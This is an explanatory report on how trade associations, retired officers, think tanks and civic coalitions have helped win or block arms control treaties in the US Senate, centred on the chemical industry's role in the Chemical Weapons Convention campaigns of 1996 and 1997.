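# How industry, veterans and civic coalitions help win or defeat arms control treaties in the US Senate

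## Why treaty campaigns need outside support

A US president can negotiate and sign a treaty but cannot bring the country into it without the Senate's "advice and consent", which under the Constitution takes two thirds of the senators present. Arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit, ban or stop testing weapons, seldom get that many votes from one party. Presidents and their opponents therefore recruit help from outside government, from groups such as trade associations, retired generals, churches, scientists and former cabinet members. These groups have no vote, but over the past sixty years they have helped win approval for some treaties and defeat others. A treaty on advanced AI would also need the Senate's approval.

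Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. According to a count quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), executive agreements, which do not need that vote, made up more than 90 percent of the agreements concluded after 1939. Congress approved one important arms accord, the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic offensive arms, by ordinary legislation. But senators protect their power to vote on treaties. In the 1990s the Clinton administration hoped to pass a change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe by simple majorities of both houses. The Senate insisted on a two-thirds vote, and the administration gave way.

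### From signature to vote

The president decides whether and when to send a signed treaty to the Senate. The negotiators have finished by then, so senators mostly give their "advice" after the fact.

The treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. Unlike a bill, which dies at the end of each two-year Congress, a treaty stays with the Senate until the Senate disposes of it or sends it back. The second strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, signed in 1979, remained there until October 2000. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again. A chairman who dislikes a treaty can therefore delay it instead of trying to defeat it. War Room (2025), the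 online journal of the US Army War College, points out that the Armed Services Committee also has influence because of its technical expertise, as does the Intelligence Committee because of its view on whether the United States could detect cheating.

Next, the treaty needs a place on the Senate's schedule. The Senate runs largely on unanimous consent, so the majority leader proposes a schedule and it stands if nobody objects. Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997) complained in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that senators had turned this courtesy into a weapon, in effect raising the votes needed to debate a treaty from sixty to one hundred.

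Under Senate rules, a lone objector cannot stop a treaty that the majority leader is determined to bring to a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the leader can move to take up a named treaty in executive session, the mode in which the Senate handles treaties and nominations, and that senators cannot debate this motion. They can debate the treaty itself at length, unless sixty of them vote for cloture, which caps the remaining time at thirty hours. The Senate also needs unanimous consent to skip either of two one-day waiting periods. An objector can therefore use up a lot of floor time, and a leader who was lukewarm to begin with may decide that the treaty is not worth it.

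The Senate considers a treaty on the floor in two stages. It may first amend the treaty itself, though it often skips this stage. It then takes up the resolution of ratification, the document by which it gives consent, and may attach reservations, understandings and other conditions. Amendments and conditions need only a simple majority, which gives opponents a second way to defeat a treaty. A changed treaty text has to go back to the other countries, and the Congressional Research Service regards renegotiating a treaty among many countries as usually infeasible. A majority of 51 senators can therefore block a treaty that might otherwise have been approved with 67 votes.

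Conditions on the resolution are milder, but they can still impose limits. In 1988 the Senate consented to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and Senate both understood it at the time. That shared understanding included what the administration's witnesses had told senators. President Reagan protested but completed the ratification.

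The last vote is on the resolution of ratification, which needs two thirds of the senators present and voting. If it passes, the president may ratify the treaty. Most treaties get this far without trouble, many of them unanimously, and only the few contested ones have campaigns.

### The arithmetic of two thirds

In a hypothetical Senate where all 100 members vote, a treaty needs 67 votes to reach two thirds. If the president's party holds 52 seats and all 52 senators vote yes, the treaty still needs 15 cross-party votes from the other 48 senators. To defeat it, opponents need a blocking third of 34 noes from the same 48.

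Suppose that 8 of the 48 have long favoured treaties of this kind, and that 24 will vote no whatever anyone tells them. Of the remaining 16, supporters must win 7 and opponents must win 10. A few dozen letters from the right people in an undecided senator's state might do more than a million from states whose senators have already made up their minds.

Absences complicate the sum. Since only senators present and voting count, a treaty passes when the yes votes are at least twice the noes:

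Y ≥ 2N

Because a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, each no vote cancels two yes votes. If a senator switches from no to yes, supporters gain one yes vote and no longer need two others to offset the no, a swing of three. If the same senator is absent instead, the swing is two, so an opponent's absence helps supporters two thirds as much as a switch to yes.

It is generous to assume that all 52 will vote for the treaty. Some members of the president's party may think he conceded too much, others that the treaty does too little, and each defector adds one to the fifteen votes the campaign needs from the other party. Still, real counts have been similar to the invented one. In the spring of 2010, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, assumed that all 57 Democrats would support the New START treaty with Russia. That left the treaty ten votes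 short, so attention turned to moderate Republicans and to senators who had backed earlier treaties. Krepon and colleagues record that two days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, supporters could rely on 56 votes, and almost twenty Republicans had not revealed how they would vote.

### What outsiders can supply

A president has thousands of officials and a press office, but he lacks standing with senators who don't want to be seen helping him. Much of the evidence on how outside groups make up for this comes from people who worked for such groups and have reason to judge their work favorably. The mechanisms they describe are still plausible, and some of their examples weaken their own case.

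Technical knowledge is the most obvious thing outside groups provide. Few senators or aides have time to master an inspection regime. Officials can explain it, but everyone knows they want the treaty approved. Amy Smithson, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, visited so many Senate offices to answer questions about the chemical weapons treaty that some people called her its "Avon Lady". Opponents bring experts too, and a senator who takes one to a colleague's office signals that he is serious.

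*New Start Treaty* (2010), by the Council for a Livable World, an advocacy group that lobbied for the treaty, reports that arms control groups and the administration also compared notes in 2010 on where each senator leaned, so the vote count drew on two sources. But John Parachini, who coordinated one of the 1997 coalitions, concluded in his essay for Krepon and colleagues that politics had mattered more than substance in the end. Some senators had attended many briefings, but their speeches showed that they had retained little.

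Presidents have more trouble getting credible judgments from the other party. Parachini's coalition wanted a poll that Republican senators would believe, so it hired a firm that worked for Democrats and one that had worked for Reagan. He found it hard to imagine a White House hiring the other party's pollsters. Likewise, an influential person's public statement for or against a treaty is most informative to senators when that person might have been expected to take the other side. Among the former officials who endorsed New START, the Council for a Livable World singled out James Schlesinger, a hawk with a record of opposing arms control treaties.

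Prominent supporters such as retired generals also give senators political cover. A senator who already thinks the treaty is sound may still fear a primary challenger, a hostile columnist or their own party's leader. "I followed the generals" is a defence that voters can understand, and it doesn't require the senator to praise the president. Presidents can need this cover too. Bill Clinton, whose own defence credentials were open to question, had as much use for the support of retired commanders as any senator did.

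Outside groups can also put pressure on senators from their home states. Members of Congress seek local newspapers' endorsements at election time, so they notice what those papers print about a treaty. Congressional offices also tend to give more weight to an individual letter from a prominent local figure than to a large batch of identical postcards, so in 1997 one activist group asked community leaders in undecided senators' states to write. Such pressure may still fail. Connie Mack, a Republican senator from Florida, voted against the treaty even though supporters had sent him thirteen editorials from eight newspapers in his state and told him that no Florida paper had opposed it.

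Finally, outside groups can give a treaty sustained attention. A president also has to deal with the budget, the economy and the next election, and often puts them ahead of a treaty. Groups that care about little else can keep the subject alive for months or years, brief new staff and keep pressing officials to act. They can also take a Senate office's complaint to the White House when the aide concerned would prefer not to make it himself. Krepon and colleagues judge that outside groups did their most valuable work in 1997 in these early months, before the president engaged. A broad public campaign helps indirectly at this stage. Favourable editorials and polls may not move the undecided senators, but they can convince a president's political advisers that the treaty is worth a fight.

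### The limit on lobbying by charities

Many of the groups best placed to do all this are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which also covers most think tanks and churches. They pay no income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, under the Code of Federal Regulations, "no substantial part" of a charity's activities may consist of attempts to influence legislation. Private foundations, which pay for much of the research on arms control, are restricted further because they owe a special tax on any money they spend on lobbying.

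The default test sets no fixed figure for how much lobbying is substantial. The IRS, the federal tax authority, considers all the circumstances, including money spent and the hours staff and volunteers put in. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its exemption, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe a tax themselves. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law-firm paper, calls this test vague, and a cautious board will take that as a reason to lobby much less than the test might allow.

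Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose to have their lobbying judged by a test based on spending alone. The scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A think tank that spends $3 million a year can therefore spend up to $300,000 on lobbying, while one that spends $100 million is limited to $1 million, or one percent. A charity that exceeds its limit in a single year owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that does so persistently over four years can lose its tax exemption.

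The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines what counts as lobbying for charities under this second test. A proposed treaty becomes "legislation" as soon as the president's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries, which may be years before the Senate receives it. Urging a senator or an aide to support that treaty is direct lobbying. A message to the public is grass roots lobbying if it expresses a view on the treaty and encourages people to act, for instance by printing a senator's telephone number.

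The exceptions are wide. A charity may publish a study that recommends a bill and even names the undecided senators, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves. The exception no longer applies if even one sentence urges readers to write to those senators.

Campaigns have organised around that line. Groups that must protect their exemption form one coalition to produce studies, briefings and articles, while groups free to lobby meet separately to share vote counts and divide up lobbying visits. Companies and trade associations, which are not charities, tend to hold their own meetings. In 1997, supporters of the chemical weapons treaty ran three coalitions at once. This arrangement requires more meetings and causes some resentment, since the lobbyists can feel that the think tanks are holding back.

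Treaty campaigns draw on several kinds of outside groups. A regulated industry can tell senators whether its companies could live with the inspections and paperwork, a point on which diplomats have little authority. Citizens' committees bring together well-known people from business, labour, science and the churches to show that support reaches beyond the peace movement. Former officials, especially those who served presidents of the other party, lend a treaty their reputation for judgment. Veterans and retired commanders address whether it would protect soldiers or expose them to danger. Opposing coalitions offer senators the same kinds of arguments and endorsements for a no vote, and they need only about half as many votes to win.

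## Why the chemical industry wanted a treaty that regulated it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Earlier arms control treaties mostly limited weapons that governments had deployed, and few private companies were inspected. Chemical weapons are harder to police because a country can make them with commercial equipment, and nearly all the ingredients have lawful uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, is one chemical step from mustard agent. Inspectors therefore have to visit civilian plants to rule out cheating. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counted roughly 20,000 chemical plants in the United States, with about a third of the world's capacity.

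The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade association for the owners of those plants, backed the treaty negotiations from 1978, helped write the inspection rules and asked the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. It did so even though the owners had obvious reasons to fight the treaty.

### From opponent to co-author

In the 1920s the industry lobbied against a ban on using chemical weapons, which some of its companies had made during the First World War. The Office of Technology Assessment dates the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their reputation. Later disasters, such as the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, gave them more reason to worry about their reputation.

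By 1978 the industry had stopped making chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce its sales. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) also expected to get a better treaty by taking part in the talks than by waiting for the result, and it recognized that opposing a ban on poison gas would make a chemical company look bad. Supporting a ban was easy while an agreement was far off, but it became harder in the 1980s as negotiators worked out what inspectors would need to see.

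Companies most feared losing confidential business information. A chemist who watches a reactor can note the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and may learn enough to copy a process that took years to develop. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said in 1989 that many members had already accepted that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential." The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records that Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, read this remark to the CMA's president, Fred Webber, at a hearing eight years later. Webber answered that Carpenter had been speaking in the middle of the negotiations and now thought the protections good enough.

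The CMA had spent much of the intervening time working on the treaty's text. In October 1987 its board formally committed the association to work for the treaty, and senior executives from ten large companies began meeting US officials regularly. In September 1989 some 400 delegates from more than sixty countries gathered in Canberra, where diplomats met representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. The conference led to an international industry forum that continued to advise the negotiators in Geneva. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the forum with several provisions that limit how far inspectors can intrude and that protect trade secrets.

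In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed expanding inspections to include random visits to any plant in the world that could make a chemical weapon or its ingredients. The draft rules concentrated on plants making chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Under the proposal, any one plant would have a low chance of a visit, and competitors elsewhere would share the burden. The US government liked the idea at first, but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites and became less willing to accept inspections than American industry was. Some developing countries wanted to shield their young industries. The negotiators widened the rules, but by less than the companies had asked.

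### Trial inspections

The CMA also tested the rules before endorsing them. Its members ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997). They also filled in draft declaration forms, which the Commerce Department revised in response to their comments. Webber told senators that the companies had put the procedures through "live-fire tests" and found them reasonable and manageable. He did not present the data, so senators had to take the industry's word for how much an inspector could have learned.

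Government trials produced less comforting results. Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described them to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. At rocket propellant plants, investigators took soil and water samples from a few feet to a few metres outside the buildings. From these they determined what kind of propellant the plant made and identified key ingredients of some classified formulas. At one of two commercial chemical plants, they could detect from samples that a batch of a chemical had been made at least three weeks after production had ended. At the other, samples from outside the buildings were enough to identify the product and some of the intermediate chemicals and reducing agents used to make it.

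William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for industry's dealings with inspectors, replied that American escorts would control where inspectors went and how they used their instruments. Bailey countered that a spy could pocket a sample outdoors and analyse it at home. Both could be right, because the CMA's trials tested whether secrets would stay safe during honest inspections, and Bailey was worried about dishonest ones. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1993 that companies could manage the risk with good preparation, such as covering sensitive equipment. It added that spies had so many other ways to steal industrial secrets that inspections might increase the threat only slightly.

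### What companies have to do

A company's duties depend on which chemicals it makes and how much. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a broad fourth group of "discrete organic chemicals", which covers most other organic chemicals. The thresholds and notice periods below come from the Office of Technology Assessment. The numbers of US facilities or companies come from Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, who gave them at the April 1997 hearing.

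| Group | Commercial use | Yearly output that requires a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection | US facilities or companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their closest ingredients | Little or none | 100 grams | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2: other possible agents and key ingredients | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | Fewer than 35 |
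| Schedule 3: older agents and ingredients in wide use | High | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | About 100 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | High | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | Up to 1,800 |

These counts were uncertain. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for clients that the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro issued after the Senate vote, quoted government estimates of about 1,000 firms for Schedule 3 and 3,000 for the organic chemicals. Part of the gap with Biden's count may come from including firms that only use a Schedule 3 chemical, since he counted those that make, import or export one.

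For most companies, the main duty was to file an annual declaration. The administration expected about 2,000 plants to file one, and more than 90 percent of those made only discrete organic chemicals. Reinsch brought the form for these plants to the hearing. The three-page form required an address, a contact and a range for total production, but not the names of the chemicals. About 140 firms that handled scheduled chemicals had to report more, including quantities for the past year and plans for the coming one. Makers of plastics, explosives, beer and wine were exempt, as were oil refineries, although the treaty's members had yet to confirm some of these exemptions.

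Routine inspections check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Reinsch expected them at about forty commercial sites a year. Plants with Schedule 2 chemicals normally have a facility agreement, negotiated by the government with the company's help, that sets in advance where inspectors may go. Each country has to accept only a small number of inspections a year for Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemicals combined, and the limit for the United States was twenty. Plants making only discrete organic chemicals would not face routine inspections until the treaty's fourth year.

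Challenge inspections worried critics more. Any member country that suspects cheating can demand one at any site in another member country, whether or not the site makes chemicals. It doesn't have to name the exact site until twelve hours before the inspectors arrive. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can cancel a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote. If the inspection goes ahead, "managed access" rules let the host cover equipment, limit sampling and close off areas, as long as it offers some other way to settle the suspicion. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), an annex on confidentiality forbids inspectors to reveal information unrelated to a violation. In the United States, a company could also refuse entry, and the government would then need a warrant.

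### Who spoke for the industry

The CMA had 193 member companies in 1997, which owned more than 90 percent of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals. Helms pointed out that these companies were a small fraction of the firms the treaty would affect. But they owned most of the plants that would face both detailed reporting and routine inspections, which Webber put at about 200. He added that a third of the CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million.

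The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, with about 260 mostly small members, also supported the treaty, as did the associations of drug makers (over 100 members) and biotechnology firms (over 650 members and affiliates). *Business backs the CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, also quoted the National Federation of Independent Business, the main small-business lobby, which expected no effect on its members. Kevin Kearns, whose US Business and Industrial Council represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies and opposed the treaty, told the Senate committee that the federation's view proved little, since many of its members were businesses like luncheonettes and insurance agencies.

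Webber first made the industry's case on moral grounds. He testified that chemical companies did not make weapons but did make products that others could turn into weapons, so they had a duty to prevent it. Congress had voted in 1985 to stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying the stockpile, and the United States already had the strictest export controls in the world, so in his view the treaty mostly required other countries to catch up. The Federation of American Scientists also lists his December 1996 article, "The US Chemical Industry Stake in the Chemical Weapons Convention", in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, a specialist journal. In his testimony, he described that stake largely as trade.

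### The price of staying outside

Members of the treaty may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with countries outside it. They could trade Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries for the first three years if the buyer certified a peaceful use, but from the end of April 2000 they had to stop buying and selling them. Schedule 3 chemicals need a similar certificate, and controls on them could be tightened after five years. The United States had pushed for these rules, which the negotiators meant to put pressure on countries such as Libya and North Korea. If the Senate refused its consent, the rules would apply to American companies.

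In 1996 and 1997 supporters often said that a ban on Schedule 2 trade would cost the industry $600 million a year. The number came from a CMA estimate of September 1996, which Webber described as the value of US exports that the ban would affect. In February 1997 the White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* repeated it as lost sales, and in early March *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reported it as lost export sales. On 10 March the CMA cut its upper estimate for exports to $227 million. When Helms confronted him with the change in April, Webber corrected the figure to between $500 million and $600 million, and said that it covered imports as well as exports.

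*Important Questions Remain*, a 1997 paper by the Senate Republican Policy Committee (RPC), breaks the total down into as much as $227 million of exports and $426 million of imports. That adds up to $653 million, slightly above Webber's range. The $227 million was 0.38 percent of the roughly $60 billion of chemicals that American companies exported each year. Supporters often mentioned the $60 billion alongside the losses, but that figure covered all of the industry's exports, and the treaty's trade rules threatened only a small fraction of them.

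Counting even $227 million as a loss assumes that all trade in these chemicals would stop, that the sellers would find no other customers or products, and that every buyer was in a country that had joined. Helms challenged the last assumption, saying that one pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the CMA's new figure and that most of it went to countries that had not ratified. Two countries outside the treaty can still trade with each other, so those sales would have been safer if the United States stayed out than if it joined. Members have to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members.

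Webber replied that all of the industry's major trading partners had signed, though signing does not make a country a member. He promised an analysis of the amiton sales, but the committee had not received it when the record was printed. If Helms was right and meant the $227 million figure, less than $114 million in exports was at risk, or about 0.2 percent of the total.

The effect of losing the imports is harder to judge. The RPC argued that American manufacturers could make the missing chemicals themselves, and that their gains would probably offset the lost exports in the long run. Companies that had to buy the replacements might have disagreed, especially if the replacements cost more than the imports had.

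Webber called the $600 million the "tip of the iceberg". Germany had already announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members from 29 April 1997, the day the treaty took effect, and he feared that customers would start to see American firms as unreliable suppliers. The resulting losses could be much larger than the Schedule 2 figures, but nobody at the hearing estimated them. Helms doubted that European governments would put up barriers against their own companies' American subsidiaries, which made up nearly 30 percent of the CMA's membership.

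The treaty also offered the industry a possible gain. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it might eventually lead the United States to relax some of its export controls on trade with other members, and that this gave the industry a strong incentive to support it. Carpenter had said something similar to the Senate. Webber told Helms that the CMA had joined a coalition backing a bill to loosen export controls, but would not support ending them for chemical weapons ingredients.

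### The cost of complying

Critics' estimates of the treaty's burden were larger than supporters' estimates of the trade losses. Spring (1996) warned in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaty might cover more than 7,700 facilities, with direct costs to business of up to $200 million a year and indirect costs that could run into billions. Two speakers at the April 1997 hearing used the same $200 million figure for different costs. The publisher Steve Forbes described it as the yearly cost to taxpayers of the treaty's international bureaucracy, while Kearns gave it as the upper end of what companies and taxpayers together would pay.

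The business witnesses also gave estimates for single firms. Kearns put the cost of an inspection at $10,000 to $500,000. Sterling Chemicals, a Texas company, wrote that it would spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 just to prepare for one and manage it. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to pay as much as $500,000 a year for paperwork at three oil refineries. But refining was exempt, and the company admitted that it did not fully understand the treaty. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, said he would not proceed with a large expansion because he didn't know what he would have to report. Biden answered that Spears's company would have no obligations.

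Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston firm with about 200 employees, testified more cautiously and took no position on the treaty as a whole. He said the declaration would not be unduly burdensome. He estimated from Environmental Protection Agency inspections that an inspection under the treaty might cost up to $50,000, but he was much more worried about protecting his company's secrets.

Webber denied that the treaty would impose a massive burden and said that its benefits far outweighed its costs. This was a judgement, since even the treaty's supporters, according to the RPC, said that no reliable cost estimates existed.

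A rough estimate from the hearing's figures is that the treaty would cost the industry about $3 million a year. Forty inspections a year at $50,000 each would come to $2 million. The Commerce Department estimated that the forms would take between 2.5 and 9 hours per chemical. If 1,800 companies spend 2.5 hours each, and 140 others spend 9 hours on each of five chemicals, the total is about 10,800 hours, or $1.1 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

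Kearns objected that most of the work was finding out which chemicals a company had, which might take hundreds of hours. If each of 2,000 companies spent 200 hours on this at $100 an hour, and each inspection cost Sterling's figure of $300,000, the total would rise to $52 million. Spring's estimate of $200 million a year comes to about $26,000 for each of his 7,700 facilities, or 260 hours of work at the same rate. It is hard to believe that a company would need that much time when it only has to tick a production range.

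Assuming a 10 percent profit margin, losing $227 million of sales would reduce profit by about $23 million, which is well above the low estimate of compliance costs and well below the high one. The direct trade penalties were therefore too small to explain the industry's support by themselves. That support makes more sense if industry leaders also cared about their reputation and wider access to foreign markets.

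The burden was also uneven. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a drug company, argued that large firms could cope with the rules far better than small ones, and that regulation could even protect the large ones from new competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that reporting would burden small companies more in proportion to their size. The smaller companies in the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association therefore had reason to complain, but the association endorsed the treaty.

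### When a regulated industry gains

An industry has most to gain from a treaty when it doesn't sell what the treaty bans, and US chemical companies didn't sell chemical weapons. The military owned the weapons, and companies had become reluctant even to supply the ingredients. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the Army a chemical it needed for new nerve gas shells, and the government gave up trying to force the sale.

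An industry is also more likely to support a treaty if it already follows similar rules at home and its foreign rivals do not, because the treaty then raises the rivals' costs more than its own. American chemical companies largely met this condition. They were used to strict export controls and to visits from environmental and safety inspectors, although foreign inspectors were new to them. They had also helped draft the treaty's rules, which made the remaining costs easier to predict.

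The trade penalties would apply to American companies only if the treaty took effect without the United States. It was due to take effect 180 days after sixty-five countries had ratified it, and the sixty-fifth did so at the end of October 1996. Before that ratification, an American refusal might have discouraged enough other countries to stop the treaty, and the penalties with it. Afterwards the companies faced a fixed deadline, although the sums directly at stake were modest.

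The remaining condition is that inspectors can check what they need to without learning what makes a company competitive. Companies were divided on this point according to the kind of chemistry they did. Johnson explained that makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene have few process secrets, because anyone can license the technology or look it up, and they compete on scale, location and the price of raw materials. A specialty company like his makes small batches by methods it has developed itself, and those methods are most of what it owns. The president of Sterling Chemicals wrote to Helms that inspections would endanger the company's secrets, but that same week a senior Sterling executive on the CMA board signed a letter supporting the treaty.

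The drug and biotechnology associations, whose members had some of the most valuable secrets, judged the protections good enough. Bailey suspected that many of those members had not looked closely. When she told one California biotechnology firm that it could face a challenge inspection, its lawyer replied that nobody would want to inspect the firm because it did not manufacture chemicals.

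## The chemical weapons campaigns of 1996 and 1997

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in both September 1996 and April 1997. The Clinton administration withdrew the treaty in September because it expected to lose, but the Senate gave its consent in April by 74 votes to 26. The treaty's text had not changed, and the November elections had not made the Senate friendlier. Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the new Senate the most conservative in recent memory. The industry's support was clearly not enough by itself, so something else must have changed the outcome.

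Michael Krepon, Amy Smithson and John Parachini wrote the fullest account of both attempts, and all three worked for the treaty. Krepon ran the Stimson Center, Smithson briefed Senate offices, and Parachini chaired the main coalition of supporters. They knew the aides and officials involved and could report conversations that nobody else heard. They also published in July 1997, when they hoped foundations would pay for the next treaty campaign, so they had a reason to credit groups like their own.

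### The withdrawal of September 1996

When the United States signed the treaty in January 1993, most people in Washington expected the Senate to approve it easily, since a vote against it could look like a vote for poison gas. The administration did little while Democrats controlled the Senate, and in November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress. After that, senators who supported the treaty did most of the work to advance it. In a bargain over a State Department bill, John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, won a promise that the Foreign Relations Committee would release the treaty by the end of April 1996. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican and the Senate's leading expert on treaties, then secured a 13 to 5 committee majority for a favourable resolution, against the wishes of the chairman, Jesse Helms. In June the Senate agreed to vote by 14 September.

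Opponents made better use of the summer. The Center for Security Policy, a conservative Washington think tank run by Frank Gaffney, faxed eight briefs against the treaty to Senate offices and journalists. Smithson doubts that many senators read them, but she found that Republican aides accepted them without question. In July aides to Helms and to Trent Lott, the new majority leader, called in industry representatives and lectured them for an hour on the havoc the treaty would cause their companies. The CMA wrote to Lott in June and again in August. But by late August Republican aides were refusing to meet industry lobbyists at all, which was extraordinary in an election season and left the lobbyists unable to reassure them.

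Few other supporters were active. Parachini counted a handful of arms control experts and business organisations, and recalled almost no letters from citizens. Supporters had no list of prominent names to match the opponents' list of more than fifty former officials. Several national newspapers ran hostile columns in the days before the vote. When senators met on 9 September to discuss the treaty, a former defence secretary spoke against it. The White House had suggested that the secretaries of state and defence might come to defend it, but sent the director of the arms control agency instead.

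Two days later Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, also came out against the treaty, and on 12 September the administration asked Lott to withdraw it. Helms and his allies said they had the votes to defeat the treaty, though nobody tested the claim.

Smithson blames both parties for treating the treaty as an election issue. Republican leaders did not want to give Clinton a Rose Garden signing ceremony weeks before the election. Clinton was well ahead in the polls, and his advisers saw no reason to fight over a treaty that few voters had heard of. *The politics of chemical weapons*, an article hostile to the treaty, also blames the administration, which it says dawdled for three years and kept the treaty's flaws secret. It suggests that an open debate might have led to ratification.

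### Three coalitions

After the election, leaders of several arms control groups concluded that their whole agenda was in danger. If the Senate rejected a treaty that Republican presidents had negotiated and that industry and the military supported, it was unlikely to approve one without those advantages. The leaders set up the Poison Gas Task Force, which Parachini of the Stimson Center chaired. It met every two weeks from January and weekly in April, and more than twenty organisations took part, including business, environmental and religious groups.

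The task force did not lobby, because many of its members were charities with a tax exemption to protect. It commissioned a poll, sent faxes, put journalists in touch with experts, and circulated letters and speeches among its members, most of whom had never worked on chemical weapons. Its staff and members sent more than 250 emails on the subject to about fifty people between late November and the end of April.

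Groups that were free to lobby met separately each week as the Monday Lobby, where they shared information for their visits to Congress. The Stimson Center and the trade associations did not attend. Companies and their allies planned their lobbying at strategy meetings held by the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA). The three coalitions had no formal ties, though some organisations belonged to more than one.

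Parachini and a few colleagues also had regular access to the government. A small group of leaders met a senior official every Monday morning, and Parachini met several officials every Thursday afternoon. One official told him that these meetings were useful partly because the government had to review its own work beforehand.

The CMA's coalition included makers of synthetic chemicals, drugs and pesticides. In 1997 its lobbyists often met senators and aides, wearing buttons that read "Stand by the Ban!" They organised letters and telephone calls, and on 14 April the associations placed an advertisement in *Roll Call*, a newspaper that covers Congress. The coalition argued that companies could tolerate the inspections and would lose trade if the United States stayed out of the treaty.

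Industry representatives could also answer detailed questions. In the week before the vote, Helms gave Republican colleagues a huge stack of paper and said companies would have to fill it all in. Industry representatives took the real forms, which were short, around Senate offices.

### Two polls

To prove that the public supported the treaty, the Poison Gas Task Force hired a Democratic firm, the Mellman Group, and a Republican one, Wirthlin Worldwide. Parachini drafted questions with the Mellman Group, and Wirthlin put them to 1,000 adults. Eighty-four percent said the Senate should approve the treaty, 13 percent said it should not, and 3 percent did not know.

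*Public strongly favors CWC* (1997), a White House news sheet, reports a poll in which respondents heard about a treaty that would "ban the production, possession, transfer, and use of poison gas worldwide". Three quarters said they would vote for a Senate candidate who favoured such a treaty, and 22 percent for one who opposed it. Even conservative Republicans preferred the treaty's supporter by more than two to one. The margin of error for the whole sample was 3.1 percentage points.

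That margin covers chance variation in the sample but not the effect of the question's wording. Opponents' main complaint was that the ban would not be worldwide, because Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not signed and other countries would cheat. Accepting the question's wording meant accepting the supporters' answer to that complaint. Moore made the same objection to asking people whether they wanted a treaty to end the worldwide danger from chemical weapons, since hardly anyone would say no.

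The pollsters did test one opposing argument, that the treaty would burden law-abiding countries with expensive rules while rogue states kept their weapons. Most respondents preferred the view that the treaty would reduce the risk of a chemical attack on American troops or civilians. This result is better evidence than the 84 percent figure, although the question still weighed a regulatory cost against the lives of soldiers.

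In April the treaty's opponents produced their own poll, for which Luntz Research, a Republican firm, had questioned 900 people. Conservative activists previewed the results for Lott on 10 April. The Center for Security Policy's press release, listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, was titled "New National Poll Shows Overwhelming Public Opposition to a Flawed Chemical Weapons Convention". Krepon and colleagues mention the poll only in a footnote, where they omit its questions and percentages but note that the firm had predicted a landslide for Dole.

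The word "flawed" in the title suggests that the pollsters described the treaty's defects before asking people whether they opposed it. If so, the two results are compatible, because most people would favour a treaty that banned poison gas everywhere and oppose a costly one that did not. Senators disagreed about which kind of treaty this was. Moore wrote that support fell steeply once people learned how intrusive and costly the treaty could be, but he gave no figures.

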